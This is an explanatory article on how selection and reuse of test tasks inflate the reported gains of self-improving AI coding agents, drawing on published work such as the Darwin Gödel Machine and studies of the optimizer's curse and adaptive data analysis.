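# Sealed Final Tests and Selection Bias in the Evaluation of Self-Modifying AI Systems

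## How a self-modifying AI system is tested

A self-modifying AI system is a program that can rewrite parts of itself. Its developers let it propose a change, score the changed version on a set of test tasks, keep the versions that do well, and repeat, often for dozens of rounds. Such systems have greatly raised their scores on programming benchmarks, but it is harder to say how much of each gain is real, because the scores used to choose versions depend partly on luck. A search that keeps the highest-scoring versions therefore keeps lucky ones along with good ones. One safeguard is a *sealed final audit*, a test of the finished and frozen system on tasks that neither the system nor its developers could see or query during the search.

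### What the system changes

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) divide an AI agent into a language model and a scaffold. The model consists of its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model: the prompts that instruct it, the memory it can read from, the tools it can call (such as a command line or a file editor), and the control logic that determines when to call the model and which of its answers to submit.

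Most published systems change the scaffold rather than the weights, because changing the weights requires more training, which is expensive, while changing the scaffold requires editing text and code, which a coding agent does anyway. Some edits are narrow. For example, Live-SWE-Agent, a system in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), mainly reworks its own tools while solving a software problem. The statistical questions are much the same whichever part changes, because they arise from how developers score and choose versions.

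### One round of the loop

In the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, a program rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that nobody can supply such proofs for a working agent. Even adding a tool may help one model and confuse another. Current systems therefore test rewrites instead of proving that they help, and a test score, unlike a proof, is an estimate with an error.

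Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues describe an *improvement loop* for coding, in which an agent edits its own code, runs a test suite, keeps the version that passes more tests, and starts again. The *proposer*, often the system itself, writes each change. Each new version is a *candidate* to replace the current version, the *incumbent*. A *grader* scores the answers. For code, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should; for other work, it may be a reference answer, a person or another model. The *selection set* is the set of tasks whose scores determine which candidate is kept.

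A version's true score is its expected score over the population of tasks that the selection set represents. A *false promotion* occurs when a loop accepts a change that does not improve the true score.

The *reported gain* of a run is the final version's score minus the starting version's, both on the selection set. The *true gain* is the same difference in true scores. Developers cannot observe the true gain directly, so they estimate it from *held-out tasks*, which have played no part in proposing, choosing or tuning any version, including the choice of checkpoint and settings. *Optimism* is the reported gain minus the true gain. For example, if the score on the selection set rises by 12 points and the true score rises by 7, the optimism is 5 points. *Score inflation* is a single version's score on the selection set minus its true score. The starting version was not chosen for its score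 on the selection set, so its inflation averages zero, provided nobody tuned it on the same tasks. The optimism of a run therefore equals, on average, the inflation of its final version.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which later systems commonly use as a baseline, edits its own Python code but leaves its language models frozen. The starting agent is deliberately simple, with one tool that runs shell commands and another that displays files and overwrites them whole. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 80-iteration search on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from open-source Python projects, which the agent must fix so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages, including C++, Rust and Python.

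An iteration begins with a parent, which the program draws at random from an archive of earlier agents. The weight of each agent in the draw rises with its score α, written as a fraction, and falls with the number n of working children it already has:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

If two agents have the same number of children, one that passes 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that passes 20%.

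OpenAI's o1 model then reads the log of a task that the parent failed, along with the parent's code, the benchmark's private tests for that task and the test results. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. The parent makes this change to its own code to produce the candidate. Typical changes let the agent view a range of lines instead of a whole file, or make it try again when its proposed fix changed only test files.

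Candidates produced in this way are tested on the same pool of tasks whose earlier results helped to shape them. This is called *adaptive reuse*. The agents could not see the private tests while solving tasks, but the model that diagnosed their failures could. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised tests.

Scoring is done in stages because it is expensive. Running 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and the full search cost about $22,000 and took about two weeks. On SWE-bench, every candidate first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. Those that pass attempt 50 more. A candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a candidate must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach a 50-task set, which is the largest stage in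 the search.

The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores low, because a weak agent may have strong descendants. Scores still influence which versions become parents and which are tested on larger task sets, and they determine which agent is named the best at the end. When Zhang and colleagues always chose the top scorer as the parent, the search reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench.

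With the ordinary rule, the system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Both reported gains were measured on tasks that had guided the search. Because the Polyglot search used only 50 tasks, Zhang and colleagues also ran the first and best Polyglot agents on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points rather than 24. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so the gain on the remaining tasks was probably smaller still. Selection would produce such a drop, though the agent's changes may also have suited the 50 tasks better than the rest.

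A further check used tasks from outside the search. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot result in particular is good evidence that the search found something generally useful. It does not show how much of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench would hold on new SWE-bench tasks, because Polyglot tests somewhat different skills.

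### SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simpler system, SICA, in which the best agent so far always writes the next one. Agents are ranked by a weighted sum of test score (half), cost (a quarter) and running time (a quarter). On a fixed random set of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, SICA's pass rate rose from 17% to 53% but varied widely along the way, with three consecutive versions scoring 44%, 27% and 53%. All the benchmarks in the paper were part of the improvement loop, so it reports no results on tasks outside the search.

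*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that chooses parents by the pooled pass rate of an agent and its descendants, because a mediocre agent can have productive descendants. The search also allocates evaluations one task at a time, so it soon stops testing an agent that keeps failing. The largest run used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 evaluations, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, after removing the 93 that overlapped with the search. On the 207 unseen tasks, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The gain was therefore 8.2 points on the search tasks and 5.3 on the unseen ones, though the unseen tasks were also harder for both the starting and final agents. A successor, *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), reports a held-out pass rate of 82.1% on a newer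 benchmark, DeepSWE, against 75.0% for a Huxley-Gödel baseline.

### How precise a score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible tasks. The score on the sample then estimates the true score, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from it. For an agent with pass rate p on n independent tasks,

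standard error of a pass rate = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Each task is scored 1 or 0. If the probability of scoring 1 is p, the score has variance p(1 − p), and averaging over n tasks divides that variance by n.

An agent that passes 50% of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If its true score is also 50%, and the same unmodified agent is tested many times on fresh sets of 100 tasks, about two-thirds of its scores will fall between 45% and 55%, and about 95% between 40% and 60%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests agents in stages, and for an agent with a 50% pass rate the standard error is about 16 points on 10 tasks, 6.5 on 60 and 3.5 on 200.

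Even these figures may be too small, because the 200 SWE-bench tasks in that search all come from three projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy), and tasks from the same project are likely to resemble each other. On a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one.

The 5-point standard error comes partly from the draw of tasks, some of which are harder than others, and partly from the agent's inconsistency, since a language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In a worked example, Miller assumes that the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. A third of the variance then comes from the draw of tasks and two-thirds from the inconsistency. Running each of the 100 tasks many times and averaging the results would lower the standard error to about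 2.9 points at best. So rerunning an agent on the same tasks does not reveal the whole error. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the example of agents that always give the same answers. Their scores never change between runs, but another 100 questions could easily reverse a lead of 52 to 50.

Ren and colleagues compared methods on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, starting from an agent that solved 60.0% of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, a difference of one task. Their own method, ELITE, reached 85.6% without scoring any candidate on benchmark tasks during the search. It reads the code of several candidates and merges compatible changes. A single run at that level on 60 tasks has a standard error of more than 4 points, so all three methods clearly beat the starting agent but are too close to rank.

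A loop has to compare two versions, and it usually runs both on the same tasks. That helps, because a hard task tends to be hard for both and its difficulty cancels out of the difference. What remains depends on the *disagreement rate* q, the share of tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Score each task +1 if only the candidate passes it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the gain d. The average of their squares is q, since every disagreement counts as 1 whatever its sign. The variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives the formula that Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive:

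standard error of a paired difference = √((q − d²)/n)

Suppose the incumbent agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, and a candidate solves 12 that the incumbent failed but fails 8 that the incumbent solved. The candidate scores 54%. The share of tasks on which their results differ, q, is 0.20, and the gain, d, is 0.04, so the standard error of the gain is √((0.20 − 0.0016)/100), or about 4.5 points. If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 100 tasks, it would have been about 7.1 points. Sida Wang found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is roughly that of a single score, which is 5 points for 100 tasks and a 50% pass rate.

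Disagreement between two versions of a system does not by itself show that the newer one is better. Kübler and colleagues compared a language model with a compressed copy and found that the two disagreed on 8.71% of test items, with no significant loss of accuracy. Some answers change even when the model is in theory identical, because different hardware or software rounds numbers differently. A *null control* is a run of the measurement, or of the whole loop, in which no real improvement is possible. The simplest null control is to score an agent against an unchanged copy of itself.

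The candidate at 54% won 12 of 20 disagreements, which could be chance. If the change neither helped nor hurt, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and the candidate would win 12 or more of the 20 about one time in four. An improvement loop makes dozens of comparisons, each with this kind of risk.

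## How keeping the best score inflates a reported gain

The errors in one agent's score average zero over many draws of fresh tasks. But when a loop tests several agents and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is usually partly due to luck, so on average it is too high. This happens even if the loop chooses only once, on tasks it has never used before.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose two projects have the same true value, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 points too high or 5 points too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four. The analyst then picks an estimate that is too high, so the chosen estimate is 2.5 points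 too high on average across all cases. If the two errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, and the bias disappears.

When errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher score of two equally good options is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. The figure is 0.85 for the best of three options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With the 5-point standard error from the 100-task example, the best score among four equally good agents would be about 5 points too high on average, and the best among ten would be nearly 8 points too high.

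Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither normal nor independent errors. Let W be the agent with the highest score and B the agent that is truly best. Then

score(W) − true(W) ≥ score(W) − true(B) ≥ score(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because W's true score cannot exceed B's, and the second because B's measured score cannot exceed W's. We did not choose B for its measured score, so the last quantity averages zero. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more, and it averages more than zero if any other agent has a chance of outscoring B.

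The bias is largest when the options are equally good. If one agent is far better than the rest, it wins whether or not it is lucky, and its score stays unbiased. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that made the bias seem to shrink too quickly as the options moved apart. For three options whose true values lie one standard error apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors, not the 0.22 originally printed. At two standard errors apart, it is too high by 0.21. With 100 tasks, where the standard error is about 5 points, three agents would need true scores about 10 points apart before the bias fell to 1 point. If a typical edit changes the true score by only a point or two, the bias is close to its maximum.

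### Selection bias in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem long before self-modifying agents existed, when they used test data to choose a model's settings. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, trained a standard classifier on an artificial problem for which they could calculate its true error rate. They tried a grid of settings and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set of 64 examples, then repeated the choice with 100 different validation sets.

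Averaged over the 100 sets, the measured error closely matched the true error, so the measurement was roughly unbiased. But each set favoured different settings, some producing models that were far too simple and others models that were far too complex, and the lowest validation error was strongly biased. With validation sets of 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones. Noise in the selection score therefore exaggerates the winner's performance and also makes the loop pick a worse winner.

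More freedom to adjust the model can make both problems worse. On 13 benchmark datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a flexible version that had a separate setting for every input feature. The simple classifier is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible one could never do worse. The flexible version did better on the selection criterion for 11 of the 13 datasets, but had higher test error on 8 of those 11.

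They also measured how much a common shortcut biases published results. Some researchers choose settings once, using all their data, and only then split the data into training and test parts. On all 13 datasets, this shortcut gave a lower error rate than repeating the choice inside each training part, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The classifier had only two settings to tune, yet in many cases the bias was about as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms. A self-modifying agent has far more than two things to adjust, though it may also test far fewer versions than a numerical optimiser does.

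### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, extend the argument from one choice to a whole run. In their model, a loop scores a starting agent and then N proposals on a fixed set of tasks, accepting a proposal whenever its score beats the current agent's. Every proposal has the same true score as the starting agent, so the measured scores differ only because of independent errors drawn from the same distribution.

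The loop still accepts some of the proposals. To succeed, a proposal needs the highest score so far. The second score in the sequence has a one in two chance of being the higher of the first two, the third has a one in three chance of being the highest of the first three, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

With 25 proposals it is 2.9, and with 1,000 it is 6.5.

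At the end of the run, the incumbent is the agent with the highest of 100 scores. If the errors are normal, the highest of 100 lies on average 2.51 standard errors above the true score. The starting agent's error averages zero, so the expected reported gain is also 2.51 standard errors. With 100 tasks and a true score of 50%, that is about 12.5 points. The log of such a run would show about four accepted changes and a score that climbs from about 50% to about 62%, which looks like progress. The expected gain on held-out tasks is zero. Grouping the same 99 proposals into fewer rounds would not lower the spurious gain, because that gain depends on how many candidates the loop scores.

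However, the assumption of independent errors is unrealistic because all the versions attempt the same tasks, so an easy or hard set raises or lowers all their scores together. The 5-point standard error includes this shared variation, but only the part of the error that differs between versions can produce a false winner. Chen and colleagues point out that if the errors are perfectly correlated, the loop accepts nothing.

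If any two of the equally good versions disagree on 20 of the 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.20/100, and each version contributes half of that. The noise particular to one version therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.20/200), or 3.16 points. Multiplying this by 2.51 gives a spurious gain of about 7.9 points instead of 12.5.

The effects of other departures from the model are harder to calculate. A proposer usually edits the incumbent, so a new candidate may inherit some of the incumbent's luck on those tasks. Rules that require a minimum margin or reject ties accept fewer changes, and ties are common when scores move in steps of one task. Chen and colleagues therefore offer the result as a reference point rather than a bound. Developers who want a figure for their own system would have to run a null control.

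### Separating shared noise from individual noise

Real proposals do differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model how large that part is. In each round of their loop, the proposer writes several candidates from the same incumbent. The loop scores them all on the same tasks and subtracts the incumbent's score from each. The model treats the result as a sum of three terms:

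measured gain of candidate k = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

- Δₖ is the candidate's true gain over the incumbent. Across candidates it follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. If proposals do harm on average, μ is negative.
- c is an error that all the candidates in the round share. It averages zero on fresh tasks.
- ηₖ is the error particular to candidate k. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation e.

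The shared error arises because every candidate is compared with the same incumbent. If the incumbent solved three fewer tasks than its true score implies, every candidate's measured gain is inflated by three tasks. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the noise particular to each candidate made up 44 to 60% of the error variance in a measured gain, and the shared error made up the rest. The model assumes that the three terms are independent.

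The shared error raises or lowers all the candidates equally, so it cannot affect which of them wins. Within a round, measured gains vary only through Δₖ + ηₖ, and their standard deviation σ is given by

σ² = s² + e²

On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds the average candidate's by σκ, where κ is the expected highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution and K is the number of candidates. For four candidates κ is 1.03, the same number as in the optimizer's curse, and for 16 it is 1.77.

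How much of this lead is real depends on how much of the variation between candidates is real:

h² = s²/(s² + e²)

This ratio is the slope of the line that best predicts a candidate's true lead from its measured lead. The covariance of the two leads is proportional to s², because noise is unrelated to true quality, and the variance of the measured lead is proportional to s² + e² with the same constant. The symbol h² comes from animal breeding, where it stands for heritability. When a breeder selects animals for an unusual trait, the offspring inherit only the fraction h² of their parents' advantage.

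The winner's expected true lead is therefore h²σκ. The rest of the measured lead is noise:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ

The same formula gives the overstatement of the winner's gain over the incumbent, because that gain is the average candidate's gain plus the winner's lead, and fresh tasks give an unbiased measure of the average candidate's gain. If the candidates are all equally good, s and h² are zero and the whole lead is noise, as in the optimizer's curse.

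Suppose a loop tests four candidates on 100 tasks. The candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise particular to each candidate has a standard deviation of 3.16 points, as in the earlier example. Then σ is √(4 + 10), or 3.74 points, and h² is 4/14, or 0.29. The winner leads the average candidate by about 3.9 measured points, of which about 1.1 are real. The table shows how these figures change with more candidates or more tasks.

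| Candidates | Tasks | Measured lead (points) | Real lead (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 100 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 400 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

A wider search finds better candidates, but it also increases the overstatement of the gain in the same proportion. Scoring candidates on more tasks makes the selected candidate's measured lead smaller and its real lead larger.

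The winner's gain over the incumbent depends on μ as well as on its lead over the other candidates. Suppose the average proposal lowers the true score by 3 points. In the first row of the table, the winner's measured gain then averages about +0.9 points, while its true gain averages −1.9.

### Testing the model on split data

Hu and Tang tested the model in loops where language models from the Qwen family rewrite their own instructions. The tasks were to classify questions by the kind of answer needed, sort bank customers' messages by purpose, and solve school mathematics problems. In one set of runs, they scored every candidate, including those the loop rejected, on 600 tasks that the loop never used, which gave them a good estimate of each one's true effect.

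They then split those 600 tasks at random, using 8 to 256 of them as a selection set and the rest to supply the true scores. For each round, they picked the candidate that scored best on the selection set and calculated its lead over the average candidate on both sets of tasks. Dividing its lead on the remaining tasks by its lead on the selection set gives the fraction of the selection-set lead that was real, which h² should predict. They repeated this over 200 splits in each of nine settings, which varied the model, the task and the software that ran the model.

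With normally distributed effects, the predicted fraction differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. When Hu and Tang replaced the normal distribution with the effects they had observed, the average error fell to 0.034. The predictions based on the normal distribution were too optimistic where a few rewrites were disastrous, because such rewrites raise s, and therefore h², but do little to separate the better candidates from one another.

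With 16 selection tasks, only between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. That share depends on how much the candidates differ, so a rule of thumb for discounting the lead can't rely on the number of tasks alone.

The agreement is good evidence that the formula describes selection correctly. It is weaker evidence that developers could predict the overstatement in advance, because Hu and Tang took the model's inputs from the same data they used to check it. They also studied only instructions, not coding agents. Coding agents are inconsistent between attempts, which adds further noise, and the model predicts a larger overstatement when noise increases and the spread of true effects stays the same.

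### Why acceptance adds to the bias

The formula describes the best candidate in a round before the loop decides whether to keep it. Most loops accept that candidate only if it beats the incumbent, which raises the average error among accepted changes. The increase is largest when most proposals are harmful.

Hu and Tang illustrate this with a single candidate whose true effect is negative and as large as the standard error of its measured gain. In the 100-task example that standard error was about 4.5 points, so the change lowers the true score by 4.5 points. The measurement error averages zero over all such candidates, but the loop accepts a candidate only when its error exceeds +4.5 points, which happens about 16% of the time. Among accepted candidates, the error averages 1.53 standard errors, or about 6.9 points. The loop therefore records an average gain of 2.4 points for a change that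 lowers the true score by 4.5.

The filter also makes the shared error inflate the reported gain. That error averages zero over all rounds, but a loop is more likely to accept a change when the incumbent happened to score too low, because every candidate's gain then looks larger than it is. If proposals were nearly always large improvements, the loop would accept them regardless of the noise, and the filter would add almost no bias.

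In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate, proposals were mostly harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on question classification, where 75 to 100% of first-round candidates beat the original. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of candidates beat the incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Stronger proposers changed these figures little.

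To see how much the filter matters, Hu and Tang examined 72 changes that ordinary loops accepted in their first round, when no earlier decision had used the selection tasks. They estimated μ and s from separate pilot runs and calculated the expected overstatement with and without the condition that the loop accepts the change. They then compared both predictions with the observed overstatement, which is the measured gain minus the gain on 600 held-out tasks.

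| Selection tasks | Predicted, ignoring acceptance (points) | Predicted, given acceptance (points) | Observed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

With 16 tasks, ignoring the filter would miss a third of the overstatement. The predicted and observed overstatement match closely at that size partly by luck, because errors in different settings cancelled out. For the smaller model on question classification, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the observed was 1.9. On bank messages, the figures were 7.0 and 12.9. Each of those averages covers only four to six accepted changes. The predictions therefore give a fair idea of the average overstatement across many loops but are unreliable for any single loop.

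## What reusing the same test tasks adds

The errors described so far would arise even if a loop drew new tasks for every round. But most loops score every round on the same selection set, which can add to these errors.

### Three sources of error

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) attributes false promotions to a loop choosing the best of several candidates in a round, testing candidates in many rounds, and building later candidates from earlier results on the same tasks (adaptive reuse).

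Statisticians have long corrected for choosing among candidates and for repeated testing by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The simplest rule, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of tests. Suppose a loop compares four candidates with the incumbent in each of 20 rounds, making 80 comparisons, and its developers will tolerate a 5% risk of any false promotion. The loop then accepts a candidate only if a useless change would do as well less than 5%/80, or about 0.06%, of the time. This keeps the total risk of a false promotion to at most 5%, however strongly the scores are correlated.

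Adaptive reuse undermines the 0.06% figure itself, which is correct only if nobody used the tasks to design the candidate. A proposer that has seen which tasks the incumbent failed may write an instruction that suits only those tasks. Such a candidate can pass the test far more than 0.06% of the time without being any better on the wider population of tasks, and how much more can't be estimated from the number of tests. Ullman points out in *Preventing Overfitting in Adaptive Data Analysis* that this happens even to analysts who correctly apply significance tests and corrections for multiple comparisons.

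### A 60% score from random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives an example that isolates the effect. In a machine-learning competition, entrants predict hidden answers, and the host publishes each entry's score on a fixed set of items. Suppose the set has 4,000 yes-or-no items, and an entrant who knows nothing about them submits 400 sheets of random answers. Each sheet has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard error of 0.79 percentage points, so almost all the sheets score between 48% and 52%.

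The entrant then flips every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, which turns a score of 49% into 51%. The sheets now average 50.63%. For each item, the entrant takes the answer that most sheets give. This majority vote scores about 60% on the leaderboard but is right only half the time on new items.

On any single item, each sheet gives the correct answer with a probability of 50.63%, so on average about 202.5 of the 400 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 200 votes are correct, which happens about 40% of the time. One sheet's score contains almost no information about the answers, but the vote combines the information from all 400 scores. The scores contain no information about items outside the leaderboard set, so the vote on those items is no better than chance.

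Blum and Hardt discard the sheets that score below 50% instead of inverting them. That leaves about 200 sheets to vote, enough for a score of about 57%. They simulated a competition with 12,000 items, 4,000 of which were used for the leaderboard. The leaderboard greatly overstated the accuracy of the final vote, which stayed close to 50% on the other 8,000 items.

Only the last of the 401 entries depended on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step can produce all of the bias. The bias can also arise when no one is trying to beat a leaderboard. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) simulates a more ordinary procedure, in which an analyst uses both the training data and a reused holdout set to pick the input variables for a classifier. With 500 variables, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although the labels were random and no classifier could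 have a true accuracy above 50%.

### How the error grows with the number of queries

Theorists call each request for a score a query. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, set out how the largest error among k queries grows in the worst case, on a set of n tasks:

- if all k versions are fixed in advance, in proportion to √(log k/n)
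- if each version may depend on earlier scores, in proportion to √(k/n)

The table gives average results for random answers to 4,000 yes-or-no items. The best single sheet represents queries fixed in advance, and the majority vote with inversion represents adaptive queries.

| Random sheets | Best single sheet (points above 50%) | Majority vote (points above 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
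| 400 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 15.5 |
| 4,000 | 2.9 | 28.8 |

Submitting 40 times as many sheets raises the best single score by less than a point but makes the vote's error almost six times as large. The vote's error depends only on the ratio of sheets to items, so 100 random sheets on 100 items would also produce a vote that scores about 79%.

The two rates come from the same formula with different counts. For m sheets fixed in advance, the chance that any of them scores more than ε away from its true accuracy is at most 2m × e^(−2ε²n). Setting this chance to 5% gives

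ε = √(ln(40m)/(2n))

With 401 sheets and 4,000 items, ε is 3.5 points. The vote is off by 10 points, so a correction that counts 401 sheets fails. The correction should count every sheet the entrant could have submitted. The entrant decides whether to invert each of the 400 random sheets, so there are 2^400 possible votes. With m = 2^400, ε is 18.7 points, and a score of 60% is no longer surprising. In the adaptive rate, k replaces log k because the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k. An entrant could also use the exact scores, not just whether each is above or below 50%. Feldman and colleagues show that counting every possible sequence of exact scores adds only a logarithmic factor.

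Nakkiran and Błasiok's *The Generic Holdout* describes the difference in terms of how many queries a dataset can support. That number can grow exponentially with n if the queries are fixed in advance. It grows only in proportion to n with ordinary adaptive reuse, though more careful methods raise it to about n². The general methods known so far all add random noise to the answers (*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, 2026). Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, no efficient method can keep answers even roughly accurate beyond about n² adaptive queries. The smallest achievable error below that limit is still an open question, according to *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026).

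The error also depends on the number of rounds of queries. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) treats queries as a series of batches, where each batch may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Developers who know there will be r batches can split the n tasks into r parts and use a new part for each batch. Each batch then gets n/r fresh tasks, and the error grows as √(r log k/n). The leaderboard attack needs only two batches, so scoring the final vote on a fresh half of the tasks would expose it. If each of the k queries is its own batch, splitting gives an error of √(k log k/n). *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) shows that this is no better than plain reuse in the worst case.

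An improvement loop often reveals more than a total score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the model that diagnosed failures read the private tests. But a proposer normally tries to solve the tasks rather than extract their answers from the scores, so an ordinary loop's behavior has to be measured and can't be predicted from the worst-case rates.

### Inflation in loops that reuse their tasks

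Hu and Tang's selection model assumes fresh tasks, but they also ran complete loops that reuse tasks. In their main study, two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds. In each round, the model saw four tasks it had failed and wrote four new instructions. The loop kept the best one if it beat the current one on the selection set.

The tasks were the same three kinds as before and came from the public datasets TREC (questions), Banking77 (bank messages) and GSM8K (mathematics). The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 items and stayed the same throughout a run. Another 600 items were held out to estimate true scores. The failed examples shown to the proposer came from a separate pool of 256 items, so changing the size of the selection set changed only the scoring.

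Hu and Tang pre-registered the study's design and hypotheses before the first run, but wrote the analysis script ten minutes after the runs began, when 16 of 336 had finished. Twelve of the held-out TREC questions had exact copies among the items available for selection and feedback, but removing them did not change the conclusions.

The table shows averages, in points, over eight runs for each row and set size. The inflation figures are for the final instruction and use held-out accuracy in place of the true score.

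| Model and dataset | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

When the selection set had 16 items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out items. With 256 items, the gap shrank to between 1 and 5 points. This decrease was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). With a 14-billion-parameter model as the proposer, 16 items still inflated scores by 14 to 22 points.

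Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, where large improvements were possible. On GSM8K, the difference in held-out gain between 16 and 256 items was well within the noise. On Banking77, the loops found no real improvement at any set size, yet with 16 items their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. Half the runs actually ended below their starting point, but developers who saw only the selection scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

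The optimism grows over a run. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 in the last ten rounds. With 256 items, it rose from zero to 1.7 points.

These totals combine all three sources of error, and adaptive reuse may have contributed little. The proposer never saw the selection items, so results on them could affect later candidates only by determining which instruction it had to rewrite. Choosing among candidates and testing repeatedly could produce errors this large by themselves. At the noise levels in these experiments, the highest-scoring of 80 equally good instructions, all written in advance, would score roughly 7 to 19 points too high on 16 items.

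In earlier exploratory runs, the failed examples did come from the selection set, which gave the proposer direct information about it. Late in those runs, optimism was 16.5 points with 16 items, compared with 13.6 in the main study. We would expect higher optimism if adaptive reuse mattered, but the difference is within the margin of error, and the two sets of runs covered different mixes of models and tasks.

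### Stronger starting points and prompt optimizers

A one-sentence starting instruction leaves a lot of room for real improvement, which can hide the optimism. Hu and Tang therefore also started loops from a competent instruction, using a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. They ran the four planned loops of each kind and added four more after seeing the results, so the combined figures are exploratory.

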